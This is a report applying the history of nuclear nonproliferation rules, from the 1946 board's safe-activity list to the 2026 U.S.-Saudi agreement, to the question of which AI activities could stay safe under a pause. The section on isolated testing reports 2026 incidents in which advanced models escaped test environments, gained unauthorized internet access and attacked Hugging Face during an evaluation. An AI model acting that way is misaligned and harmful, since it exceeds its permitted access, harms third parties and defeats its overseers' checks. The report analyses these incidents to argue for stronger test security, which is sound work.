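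Selection bias could hide a real effect in Miller's study if suppliers had refused reactors to the countries most likely to seek weapons. He looked for such cases and found that foreign governments had tried to block reactor sales to Libya and Iran but succeeded only with Libya, which was already seeking weapons. Reverse causation is less of a threat to his conclusion than to Fuhrmann's, since governments that ordered reactors because they wanted bombs would raise his estimate, which was still close to zero.

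No one can settle the question by experiment, because that would require giving reactors to countries chosen at random. The evidence that help with enrichment, reprocessing and weapon design makes weapons more likely is fairly strong, because the statistical results match histories such as Israel's and what engineers say about the role of experience. Power reactors that run on imported fuel probably have a small effect at most. The evidence on training and research cooperation is the hardest to interpret, because a government that wants a bomb can easily request both for supposedly peaceful purposes.

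### Thirty-one capable countries, ten with the bomb

Of the 31 latent states in Fuhrmann and Tkach's count, ten acquired nuclear weapons and about two in three did not.

People in the early 1960s expected nuclear weapons to spread much further than they did. C. P. Snow's warning of a dozen or more nuclear states was typical. In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters he feared there would be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 unless efforts to stop the spread succeeded. By the end of 1975 six countries had tested a device, and Israel had weapons without an acknowledged test.

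This record gives considerable support to optimists. Most countries that learned to make fissile material did not go on to build weapons. Even the figure of one in three exaggerates the danger of civilian programs, because some of the ten countries that built weapons had built their plants for that purpose. Excluding the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes, five of the remaining 26 countries built weapons, or about one in five. Two of those five, Israel and North Korea, also did not get their weapons through a power program.

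Pessimists use the same numbers to argue that one in five is a high rate for an outcome this serious, and that the other 21 countries have had more time since the count ended in 2012. A country that has not yet built a weapon may still do so, and it can move faster than one without a plant. Miller replies that a latent state cannot start a nuclear war, but this is true only while it stays latent. The Belfer Center's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, an announcement of his seminar on the subject, reports a third reason he had given for restraint. An energy program lets a government hedge, so it has less reason to finish a weapon. A pessimist could answer that governments value a hedge because it can be turned into a weapon later.

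The early forecasts may also have helped prevent the spread of weapons they predicted. Governments that feared twenty nuclear powers wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty, formed the suppliers' group and threatened their own allies. Miller therefore calls the belief that reactors spread bombs a partly "self-defeating prophecy". If he is right, the number of nuclear powers is low because those policies worked, which does not show that the technology was harmless or that the number would stay low without them.

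The policies may be getting harder to apply. In 2017 about 60 power reactors were under construction worldwide, but American firms had won only four of the export sales, and Russia had become the leading supplier. Miller thought the United States could still use trade, banking and military aid as leverage, and he recommended that it sell more reactors to regain influence. He advised against requiring every customer to renounce enrichment and reprocessing, because buyers could go to less demanding sellers. Fuhrmann drew nearly the opposite lesson, that the United States and other major suppliers should reconsider helping foreign nuclear programs at all.

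## How boundaries fail and how nuclear rules were revised

Suppliers who want to withhold dangerous help have to decide where the danger begins, and governments have drawn that line in several places since 1946. The lines gave way for different reasons:

1. Someone classed an activity as safe although it had been dangerous all along.
2. Technology or knowledge changed, and a sound classification went out of date.
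3. Governments relabeled a dangerous activity as harmless, by renaming it or by declaring its purpose peaceful.
4. Steps that were harmless one at a time added up to a capability.
5. A state stopped obeying the rules, openly or in secret.

Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. Better physics can correct a wrong classification, and regular review can catch new technology. Relabeling is less effective when rules classify a plant by what it can do, whatever its owner calls it. Accumulation will go unnoticed unless someone keeps a running total. When a state leaves the rules, the problem is enforcement, and a better definition will not help.

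| Case | How the line failed | On the dangerous list in 1946? |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors and "denatured" plutonium | Wrong class | No, the board called such reactors marginal |
| India's CIRUS reactor | Relabeling | Yes |
| Japan's reprocessing plants | Relabeling | Yes |
| Pakistan's centrifuges | New technology | Yes |
| Iran's enrichment plants | Relabeling, accumulation, leaving the rules | Yes |
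| North Korea's reactor and reprocessing plant | Relabeling, leaving the rules | Yes |
| Iraq's hidden program | Leaving the rules, in secret | Yes |
| Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea and Taiwan | Relabeling, though all four stopped | Yes |
| Training and small reactors such as India's Apsara | Accumulation | No |
| Reactor fuel enriched to 10–20 percent | Wrong class, new technology | Making it, yes; using it, no |

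In seven of the ten rows, the board had already listed the activity as dangerous. Relabeling is the most common failure. The centrifuge undermined the board's hope that a forbidden plant would be easy to see, but it did not invalidate the board's classification.

### Export lists after India's test

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids members to export specially designed nuclear equipment without safeguards, but it doesn't name the equipment. In 1971 a group of exporting countries, chaired by the Swiss official Claude Zangger, began writing a list, which they published in September 1974. It became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers the demand for inspection. The list was not a response to India's nuclear test four months earlier, because the work was already well under way by then.

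The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed in response to India's nuclear test and first met in London in 1975. It included France, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so was not bound by its export rules. The guidelines the group published in early 1978 closed several of the gaps that India had used. Customers now had to promise not to use their purchases for any nuclear explosive, including one described as peaceful. Safeguards also had to apply to plants that customers built themselves with supplied technology for enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production. This rule would have covered India's plant at Trombay, which was built from purchased American designs.

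The suppliers' rules still had two gaps. A customer could keep its other nuclear plants closed to inspectors as long as it opened the imported items to them. The suppliers' group did not make inspection of all a country's nuclear material a general condition of sale until 1992, eighteen years after the Indian test. The list also covered only goods made specially for nuclear use, so a government could buy machine tools, strong metals and electronics as ordinary industrial goods and assemble a plant from them. Pakistan did this in the 1970s, when A. Q. Khan's laboratory bought from suppliers he had come to know in the Netherlands. The group nevertheless held no meetings between 1978 and 1991.

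### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had belonged to the treaty since 1969, and the IAEA regularly and correctly reported that it could account for all the material Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers there. They found a large secret program that had tried several methods of enrichment, partly at Tuwaitha, where the agency had been checking declared fuel for years.

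The suppliers' group reacted within about a year. In 1992 it adopted a second list, of dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Members license these sales one by one and are supposed to refuse them if the goods might go to an uninspected nuclear program or a weapon.

Changing the inspections took longer. In 1997 the IAEA's governors approved the Additional Protocol, the stronger agreement that Japan later accepted. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, writes that the protocol was meant to close gaps exposed by the secret programs of Iraq and North Korea. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), it goes beyond ordinary safeguards and lets inspectors visit places that hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops, research laboratories and uranium mines. They can also come at short notice, take environmental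 samples over a wide area and ask to see undeclared sites. These powers bring inspections closer to what the 1946 board thought necessary, which was watching every stage from ore to weapon.

The protocol has had some success. In 2004, South Korea admitted to undeclared experiments when it made its first declarations under the protocol. But the treaty does not require members to accept it. By the Arms Control Association's count, 144 states and Euratom, the European nuclear agency, have ratified such a protocol. Iran applied the protocol under the 2015 agreement and stopped in 2021.

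The delays look very different depending on whether one counts from a specialist's warning or from the event that made the problem public.

| Warning | Public shock | Revision | Years after the warning | Years after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harold Knapp on the spread of reactors and reprocessing, 1955 | India's test, 1974 | Suppliers' guidelines, 1978 | 23 | 4 |
| Pakistan's purchases of parts, by 1978 | Iraq, 1991 | Dual-use list, 1992 | 14 | 1 |
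| A. E. Cameron on hidden centrifuge plants, 1961 | Iraq, 1991 | Additional Protocol, 1997 | 36 | 6 |

The delays look long partly because people remember the warnings that came true. Governments also received many that did not, such as C. P. Snow's forecast of a dozen nuclear states, and they could not have rewritten the rules for each one. Still, in all three rows, specialists had identified the right problem more than a decade before anyone changed the rule.

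The dual-use list came fastest, probably because exporting countries needed only each other's agreement. The Additional Protocol applies only to countries that consent to it, so a government with something to hide can refuse. The 1946 board wanted the authority it proposed to review the line between safe and dangerous work constantly. No later institution has had a comparable duty for the whole field.

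### Where the 20 percent limit came from

Regulators guard low-enriched uranium, below 20 percent uranium-235, less strictly than uranium above that level. The history of this limit is mostly about cost and convenience rather than physics. R. Scott Kemp, an MIT engineer who studied centrifuge programs, and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists reconstructed that history in *Science* in 2024 with Mark Deinert, Richard Garwin and Frank von Hippel.

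In 1954, as the United States prepared to export research reactors under Atoms for Peace, the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos studied which grades of uranium could be used in a bomb. From these studies the Atomic Energy Commission concluded that fuel enriched to less than 10 percent could not be used in weapons in any quantity, and that fuel between 10 and 20 percent was of "weapon significance" if a country had enough of it. The commission still allowed exports of fuel enriched up to 20 percent, partly because reactors running on less enriched fuel would cost more, but it required that the quantities stay below the significant amount.

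That condition disappeared from the security rules for American users. After a new study in the mid-1960s, the commission exempted any quantity of uranium below 20 percent. In 1979 its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, set 20 percent as the lower limit for weapons-usable uranium in its physical protection rule. The reasons are unclear because the details remain classified. Kemp and colleagues suggest that research reactors held too little fuel to matter, and that regulators thought simultaneous thefts from several reactors were implausible. An industry panel that advised the commission also expected most future reactors to run on plutonium, a much better bomb material, which would have made the extra risk from uranium seem trivial.

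In 1984 J. Carson Mark, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos for nearly three decades, told Congress that uranium enriched to as little as 10 percent could be used in weapons, but the limit stayed at 20 percent.

The 1946 board's working rule had tested both the quality and the amount of material, but the American rule now tested only quality. This did little harm while the amounts were small.

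### New reactor fuels and the case for a lower limit

Many companies now want to build reactors that need fuel enriched above the usual 3 to 5 percent, often to 19.75 percent, just under the 20 percent limit. The industry calls this fuel high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU. Kemp and colleagues use the term for uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, while Arms Control Today starts the range at 5 percent. Some of the proposed reactors would hold many tonnes of it, so a single reactor might contain enough for a weapon.

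Kemp and colleagues argue that if this becomes a standard fuel without new restrictions, countries could lawfully make and stockpile it and would then be "only days away from a bomb". They proposed limiting power-reactor fuel to less than 10 to 12 percent. Failing that, they wanted large stocks above this level guarded as strictly as highly enriched uranium, to prevent theft rather than only detect it early, as current standards aim to do. They expected many reactor designs to go ahead under a lower limit at modest extra cost. They also asked Congress to order a new study by weapons-laboratory experts and have an independent body check it, because the Department of Energy had a conflict of interest in paying companies to develop the fuel.

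Critics replied within months. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, found the argument unconvincing in several respects. They thought that governments should weigh the risks against the benefits when setting the limit, and that a lower limit would do real damage to nuclear technology. The American Nuclear Society (2024), which represents more than 10,000 professionals in the field, sent an open letter to the editor of *Science* raising its concerns.

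Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for American nuclear weapons, also responded. IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) reports that she was "finalizing plans" to commission a study from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. She listed the type of reactor and the fuel's amount, form and enrichment as important factors. If she is right, no single enrichment percentage can separate safe fuel from dangerous fuel, and a test of amount would have to return in some form. Lyman's *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (2025) maintains that nobody had adequately considered how the new fuel would affect terrorism and proliferation.

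Outsiders can't fully judge how practical such a weapon would be, since the data are secret. The history is easier to check and supports at least part of the article's case, because the government's own experts advised in 1954 that uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent could matter in large quantities. How much a lower limit would cost the industry is a separate dispute. Kemp and colleagues also present their range as a balance of risks and benefits, so their disagreement with Cosgrove and Read is mainly about which risks and benefits to count.

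The government and the industry have been spending money on the assumption that the limit will stay. In 2018 the American nuclear industry's lobbying organization asked for more than a hundred tons of the fuel a year by the end of the decade, and Congress has since provided billions of dollars in subsidies. According to Arms Control Today, two of the three enrichment contracts of January 2026, worth $900 million each, are for this fuel. General Matter, which won one of them, began preparing its site before it had permission to produce the fuel. The American rules for making, moving and using the fuel commercially were still unfinished in June 2026. If a review now favored a limit of 12 percent, companies would already have plants and designs built around 19.75 percent. The 1946 board worried about the same difficulty when it asked how to take back an activity that nations had been told was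 safe.

### The Emirati and Saudi agreements

The 20 percent limit also appears in 123 agreements, named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. American law requires one with another country before companies can export reactors or fuel there. The agreement with the United Arab Emirates, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), defines highly enriched uranium as uranium enriched to 20 percent or more and runs for thirty years. Either government can ask for a review to account for new technology, but both must agree to any change.

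Article 7 of the Emirati agreement bars the country from having plants for enrichment, reprocessing, heavy-water production or plutonium fuel. This covers much of the 1946 list of dangerous activities, and here the two governments agreed to the ban by contract. The Emirates had already announced that they would buy their fuel abroad, and Article 7 made that policy legally binding. Arms Control Today reported in 2009 that an earlier version of the agreement lacked the article. Critics objected at the time that the restriction did not apply to other possible suppliers, such as France.

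The United States and Saudi Arabia signed an agreement in July 2026 on quite different terms, and President Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August.

| | United Arab Emirates, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Forbidden | Possible later if both governments agree in writing |
| Reprocessing | Forbidden | Only with American consent |
| Additional Protocol | Required before any exports | Not required |
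| Length | 30 years | 30 years |

The agreement neither authorizes enrichment in Saudi Arabia now nor rules it out, although Trump has said that there will be none. According to the Arms Control Association, the two governments would first carry out a two-year study, after which they could agree to enrichment of up to 5 percent. A second study could lead to a limit of 20 percent. Two side letters that might settle the question are classified. The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study did not support an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another supplier after ten years, but published documents do not confirm this.

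The staged design could let the customer gradually accumulate capability. A feasibility study is harmless, a plant for ordinary reactor fuel is lawful under the treaty, and raising the plant's limit afterward would look like an adjustment. But every stage needs written American consent, so Washington has several chances to stop the project if it is willing to refuse a customer that has already paid for part of it.

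Supporters of the agreement say that Saudi Arabia would otherwise buy from China or Russia. FDD, a Washington research institute, responds in *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026) that there is no public evidence of either country offering Saudi Arabia enrichment. Some reports describe a "black box" plant that Americans would build and run without letting Saudi staff see the technology. The Arms Control Association points out that information could still leak and that a future Saudi government could seize the plant. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would build a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did.

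The United States and Saudi Arabia have written a special safeguards agreement for the IAEA to apply instead of the Additional Protocol. Inspectors could visit sites involved in the cooperation on 24 hours' notice, but they would apparently gain no right to request access to undeclared sites. The main lesson of Iraq was that inspectors need that right. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has nevertheless called the inspection terms satisfactory, according to *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. By FDD's count, the United States has nuclear cooperation agreements with 51 countries that have the protocol in force and only two that do not.

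The Saudi arrangement could also weaken a rule that the suppliers' group adopted in 2011, after years of debate that followed the exposure of Khan's network. Under the rule, members should sell enrichment or reprocessing technology only to countries that have the Additional Protocol in force or, until they do, other safeguards approved by the IAEA's governors. Washington might claim that exception, since the governors must approve the Saudi arrangement. But the exception seems to be meant for customers that intend to adopt the protocol, and Saudi Arabia has refused. The rule is not binding, so the other suppliers could only object or follow the American example.

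At the start of December 2026, the Senate had not voted on a resolution to block the agreement. The agreement was due to take effect after 14 December unless both houses voted against it, and Trump could veto their resolution. He had also said that he would not complete the agreement unless Saudi Arabia recognized Israel, a condition that is not in the text.

The outcome also matters for the Emirates, the first country to give up enrichment in an agreement with the United States. That agreement promises them terms no less favorable than those of any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. Homeland Security Newswire's *U.S.‑Saudi Nuclear Deal Invites Proliferation Risks … Unless Safeguards Are Written In* (2026) notes that they may renegotiate if a neighbor gets better terms. If Washington approves a Saudi enrichment plant, the Emirates could ask to be released from their promise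 not to enrich.

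## Whether any AI activity is safe in the 1946 sense

Researchers studying how to govern artificial intelligence have gone back to the 1946 plan and to the inspections that replaced it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the years from 1944 to 1951, when the shock of the atomic bomb briefly led people to take seriously proposals that would normally have looked naive. They blamed the collapse of the Baruch Plan on the growing Cold War, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics.

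Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including Zaidi and Dafoe's. Some adapt a single nuclear institution, for example by proposing an inspectorate modeled on the IAEA. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, proposes that countries regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and withhold essential inputs from states that don't join. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) come closest to the 1946 board by reviving the idea of international control, though they admit that it would require states to give up much of their sovereignty and has no modern precedent.

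By 2026 some proposals went as far as an agreed pause. In Plan A, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios about advanced AI, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other. They pause in 2035, when the best models match top human experts, and resume in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes how the two countries would check on each other. Each would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and developers could train models only at audited sites. Under the agreement Gan models, both countries stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Such a pause needs a line between work that must stop and work that may continue, and the 1946 board had tried to draw one for atomic energy.

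### What the test would ask of AI

Developers train an AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model performs well on text, images or other data. The finished model is a file of those numbers, and anyone who has the file can run the model as often as their equipment allows. Training and running a model both use compute, the computing power of specialized chips, measured in operations.

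The board knew what it wanted to prevent and could divide making an atomic weapon into three problems. There is no agreed equivalent for AI. Gibbons, writing in September 2026 for the American defense website War on the Rocks, gives examples of what people fear, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks on essential infrastructure. Gan's model concerns catastrophic failures and loss of control over AI. Based on these concerns, an AI activity would be safe in the 1946 sense if, with minimal supervision, it could not contribute to such a catastrophe, whatever the people doing it intended.

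### Small training runs and existing models

A small training run looks like the small research reactors on the board's safe list. The board could rely on a power limit because physics ties a reactor's power to the plutonium it can make, regardless of its staff's skill. India's Apsara reactor would have needed more than 25 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. Compute is a less reliable guide to what a model can do, because better methods get more from the same number of operations.

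Pooling the fuel from many small reactors was not a practical way to make a weapon, but the knowledge from small training runs is much easier to pool. A laboratory can try a new method in hundreds of cheap runs and then use the best version in one large run. Indian engineers learned a good deal from the Apsara reactor, but they could not make a bomb without plutonium. An AI laboratory may already own the chips it needs to apply what it learns from small runs at full scale.

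Methods also spread between countries. In Gan's model, a country six months behind the leader gets about 81 percent of its initial progress from knowledge that reaches it from the leader's work. That figure comes from the model's assumptions rather than from measurement, so it shows only how large the effect could be.

The size of a training run can also understate what a model can do. A developer can train a small model on answers written by a much larger one, giving it some of the larger model's abilities without repeating that model's training. A limit on the size of the small run would not count the compute used to train the large one.

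Some training runs are safe in the 1946 sense. A student who trains a model to sort photographs of leaves is about as far from causing a catastrophe as a doctor using radioactive tracers. Runs are presumably harmless below some size between that student's run and those of the largest laboratories. But nobody can derive that size from physics, as the board could for reactors.

Running an existing model resembles the board's marginal case, a power reactor that uses up fissile material without making any, because a model does not normally become more capable by answering questions. In practice such a reactor would still have made some plutonium, and something similar may be true of advanced models, since people can use them to do AI research. Gan assumes that, with the same compute, research goes ten times as fast with a model that surpasses human scientists as with one that can only automate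 the engineering. If that is roughly right, running a strong model helps build a stronger one.

A data center could be converted to dangerous use faster than a power reactor. The board counted on two or three years' warning before a power reactor's fuel could become weapons, but the chips that run models for customers can also be used for research. In Gan's baseline, a laboratory uses half its compute to make models more capable and 5 percent for safety, which leaves 45 percent for customers. An operator could move that 45 percent to research largely by changing the software, although some chips designed for running models are poor at training them. In this respect, a data center is more like the centrifuge plant that George Kolstad described to Congress in 1960, which could make reactor fuel or weapons uranium depending on its plumbing.

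Much also depends on who holds the model. If a company keeps it on its own computers and sells access, it can cut a customer off, much as the 1946 authority could have stopped leasing fuel. If the company publishes the file, it can't take it back. An old, weak model is harmless either way, so "existing models" includes models on both sides of the board's line between safe and dangerous.

### Safety research

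Safety research tries to make models less likely to cause harm, and most proposals for a pause would let it continue. Its closest nuclear parallel is Sweden's "protection research", which strayed at least twice into studying what weapons production would require. Both names describe what the researchers hope to achieve, which does not count under the 1946 test.

The overlap exists in practice as well as in wording. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, including to people who want to misuse it. Stafford and colleagues (2022), whose work is included in Hatz's review, modeled a technology race and found that investing in safety could increase the risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Researchers may also need to have a dangerous model to study how one behaves.

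Sharing the results raises a problem that nuclear officials also faced. Ding (2024) studied American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety and found that, for the more complex technologies, each side risked exposing sensitive information, so cooperation needed a high degree of trust. Plan A would require transparent research from two rivals that are pausing because they do not trust each other much.

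The Swedish comparison is too harsh in one respect, because successful safety research would reduce the danger from AI itself, while learning to survive a nuclear attack does not make bombs less destructive. In Gan's model, what researchers learn about safety lowers the risk from every later and stronger AI system. Ord (2022) gives a reason not to delay this work. He points out that Soviet spies got through the security of the wartime bomb project, and he expects rivals to stay close behind any leading AI laboratory, which would leave the leader little time for safety work at the end.

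In another respect, the comparison makes AI research look safer than it is. Sweden never had a plant to separate plutonium, so its designs could not become weapons. A leading AI laboratory is not missing any such step. It uses the same staff, chips and models for safety research as for its other work, so an inspector would have to understand the experiments to tell which kind of research was under way. The 1946 board treated explosives research as both dangerous and necessary. Safety research on the strongest models probably belongs in the same category, and calling it safe would hide the reason for allowing it, which is that it is needed despite the danger.

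### Testing in isolated environments

Before releasing a model, developers test what it can do, often in a computing environment that is supposed to be cut off from the outside world. People tend to assume that whatever happens there is harmless.

This assumption proved wrong in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reported that advanced models had gone beyond their test environments and gained unauthorized access to the internet. A *Foreign Affairs* essay, published in Russian by Minval Politika, describes these reports. In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked a real company, Hugging Face, during an OpenAI evaluation, according to Gibbons. According to the essay, these incidents remain ambiguous and have not yet caused large-scale damage.

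Denatured plutonium is the closest nuclear parallel. Many readers in 1946 took denaturing as a guarantee against weapons use, but it was only an obstacle. An "isolated" AI environment is also an obstacle, and its builders can overestimate its strength.

The board asked whether a plant would be safe whatever its operators intended, because only operators could intend anything. Denatured plutonium stays where it is until somebody decides to misuse it. But in the July incident, nobody at OpenAI intended an attack, and the agents carried one out while doing a task their testers had set. An AI version of the 1946 test must therefore require that an activity be safe whatever the operators want, and also whatever the model does.

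The incidents are evidence about the test environments those companies were using, and Gibbons's first recommendation is stricter security standards for them. They do not show that every test environment will leak. Giving up testing would be worse, since developers would then learn what their models could do only after customers had them.

### Building applications

Most people who work with AI build applications, such as programs that draft letters or schedule hospital beds, using models that someone else trained. This seems similar to the use of radioactive tracers, the clearest item on the board's safe list. Both have many users with ordinary purposes, and the benefits come mainly from leaving those users alone.

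A tracer contains too little radioactive material to make a weapon. But an AI application usually sends requests to a large model running elsewhere, so even a program that suggests recipes may have access to nearly everything the model can do. Its developer may also connect the model to email, payment systems or laboratory equipment, letting it act in ways its testers never tried. According to Gibbons, the main harm from released models comes at this stage, when individuals use them maliciously on a large scale. Suppliers can restrict what their models will do for customers, and many applications are harmless because of those restrictions.

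Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, includes a proposal for an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications. Governments tried to classify a research reactor in India by its purpose, but "peaceful" turned out to include a nuclear explosion. Classifying applications by the underlying model's abilities would be closer to the 1946 method. The risk of catastrophe is also the wrong test for the great majority of applications. A hospital that schedules beds with AI needs to know whether the program makes mistakes that harm patients, which is a matter for hospital regulators.

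### The case against the comparison

Critics of the nuclear analogy would say that applying the 1946 test to AI was bound to go badly, because the test was made for a technology with very different properties.

The most damaging difference between nuclear material and AI models is that models can be copied. According to Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the *Foreign Affairs* essay, people can track and count the materials for a bomb, but they can copy, transfer and adapt AI models. If somebody removes plutonium from a store, less remains, and inspectors who measure carefully may notice. The IAEA's accounting depends on such losses, but copying a model leaves the original in place, and anyone with one copy can make a thousand more. The board's other instruments fail for the same reason. An authority that owned every model and leased them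 out could not tell whether a customer who returned a model had kept a copy.

AI firms are also in the position that governments held in 1946. Participants at a meeting reported by FAS (2026) observed that states developed and tightly controlled nuclear technology, while the private sector overwhelmingly drives AI research and no international mechanisms govern it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty binds governments, which could make promises about plants because they owned or licensed them. Gibbons points out that the heads of AI companies have no democratic mandate for decisions that could affect millions of people. An American president, by contrast, can be impeached, and officers can refuse an unlawful order to launch. She adds that states with nuclear weapons go to great lengths to keep them in their own hands, while AI companies earn money by spreading their models quickly and widely.

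This objection is a little weaker than it sounds, because companies were always involved in nuclear work. Union Carbide ran Oak Ridge, Vitro sold India the designs for a reprocessing plant, and a French manufacturer was to build South Korea's. Governments controlled those firms through ownership, export licenses and loans, and they could try the same with AI companies. But they would be starting late, when the companies already have most of the expertise. The 1946 board warned that inspectors who know less than the operators will fall behind.

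The *Foreign Affairs* essay also argues that people who borrow from the nuclear system overrate it. It was American pressure or cost that stopped several states from building weapons, and determined states such as Pakistan built them anyway. The system also grew out of fear after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and AI has had no comparable event to create lasting public support for controls. Nuclear technology has fairly few uses, whereas AI is entering almost every part of the economy, so controls on it would affect far more people.

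Some critics think the analogy itself does harm. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks.

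### Counting chips instead

Defenders of the analogy reply that the critics are comparing the wrong things. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described the most powerful models as nuclear materials that can become weapons, and the objection that models can be copied nearly defeats that comparison. Other writers in Hatz's review compare fissile material with advanced chips. Chips can't be copied by pressing a key, and making them takes a long, specialized supply chain where governments can intervene. A large data center, much like the wartime plant at Oak Ridge, is full of equipment and uses a great deal of electricity. According to Minval Politika, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed an arrangement modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in which only states with adequate regulation at home could have powerful chips.

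Chips can be counted, but a count helps less with telling safe work from dangerous work, because it measures how much work a country could do and not which work it is doing. The IAEA has a similar difficulty in Japan, where it can account for the plutonium without learning anything about the government's plans. Running a trained model for a few users takes far fewer chips than training it did, so a thief with a copied model might need very few. More efficient training could also make data centers easier to hide, as the centrifuge did for enrichment plants.

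Gan estimates how much time chip counting might provide. In Gan's example, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has paused. Both sides keep installing chips during the pause, so after two years the catch-up time falls to under six months. Much as with breakout time, monitoring has to become more intensive as the catch-up time shrinks, and at some point one of the countries finds the monitoring more of a burden than the agreement is worth.

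| Assumption in Gan's example | How long a voluntary pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 months |
| Both sides do matching, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months. Gan presents the numbers as an illustration, not an estimate, and they leave out the security risk of letting in a rival's inspectors, which the 1946 board took very seriously. They do show how much the results depend on cheap monitoring. The extra months in the second row also depend on verification, since they come only if inspectors can recognize safety research.

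Hatz defends the analogy differently, arguing that many of the works in the review do not claim that AI closely resembles nuclear technology. They use the nuclear record for concepts, warnings and evidence that governments once took radical proposals seriously, and finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a useful result. That seems right about the 1946 test, which is useful here because its question makes sense for any technology, even though the answers differ from one technology to another. Applying the test also forces people to define their terms. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay on what AI can learn from nuclear verification, calls definitions "really annoying (and critical)".

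### Safe under which conditions?

None of the five activities passes the test as a whole. Each includes some work that would pass, such as training a tiny model, and some that clearly would not. Whether particular work passes depends mostly on how capable the model is, who can access it and what surrounds it. The conditions below are a rough attempt to say when each activity might qualify.

| Activity | Might be safe if | Who could check |
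|---|---|---|
| Small training runs | Compute stays under a limit that someone keeps revising, and the training data do not come from a much stronger model | The data center's owner, from its records |
| Running existing models | The model is too weak to help much with serious harm or with AI research | Independent testers, before release |
| Safety research | It uses weak or already public models | Colleagues and publishers, easily |
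| Testing in isolation | The environment would hold even if the model did the worst it could | Outside security specialists |
| Building applications | The model is weak, or its supplier limits what it does and can cut off access | The supplier |

Calling an activity "safe under conditions" is useful if the conditions describe the thing itself, such as a reactor's power or a model's measured abilities, and can be checked without judging anybody's motives. Canada's condition for CIRUS was a promise about purpose, and it failed at the first serious disagreement. One objection is that "safe under conditions" only means "licensed", so the word "safe" should be dropped. But the 1946 board's own list was also conditional, and apart from tracers very little on it was safe without the authority behind it.

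The definition also allows only "a minimum of supervision", which excludes more AI work than any other part of the definition. Auditing the data centers where models are trained and having inspectors read the research is far more than a minimum. Work that needs this much supervision may be worth allowing, and safety research on strong models probably is, but under the board's working rule it would be "possibly safe, with some supervision" at best.

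## How fast a fixed list of safe AI activities would go out of date

A compute limit might make small training runs safe, but only while somebody keeps revising it. A static list, meaning a list of permitted activities with no procedure for changing it, would leave the limit where it was first set. How much that matters depends on the list's decay time, which is the time until an activity on the safe list can produce what the list was meant to reserve. The dates of the nuclear cases give a rough estimate for the nuclear list. For AI, researchers have measured how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, and we can calculate a decay time from that rate.

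### Decay times of the nuclear list

In most of the well-known nuclear failures, such as India's CIRUS reactor, governments relabeled work that had been on the dangerous list from the start, so the list of safe activities had not gone out of date. That leaves few cases in which an activity really classed as safe turned out to be dangerous.

| Activity classed as safe | What happened | Decay time |
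|---|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers, 1946 | They still cannot contribute to a bomb | None in 80 years |
| Small research reactors, 1946 | They still make too little plutonium to matter | None in 80 years |
| Power reactors with denatured fuel, 1946 | The United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962 | At most 16 years |
| Any amount of uranium enriched below 20 percent, American rule of the mid-1960s | Companies now plan reactors that would hold tonnes of it | About 60 years |

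The 16 years for power reactors is an upper limit, because the classification was probably wrong from the start. The scientists' correction of April 1946 suggested this, and the test only confirmed it. The uranium rule is a better example of a rule going out of date, because it stayed the same while companies planned to use larger amounts of fuel.

The centrifuge made a different part of the 1946 plan out of date, the expectation that a forbidden enrichment plant would be easy to see. That expectation lasted about 14 years, until Union Carbide's 1960 study. The board had hoped for arrangements that would stay valid for a decade or two, and on this evidence that hope was reasonable.

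### A limit on training compute

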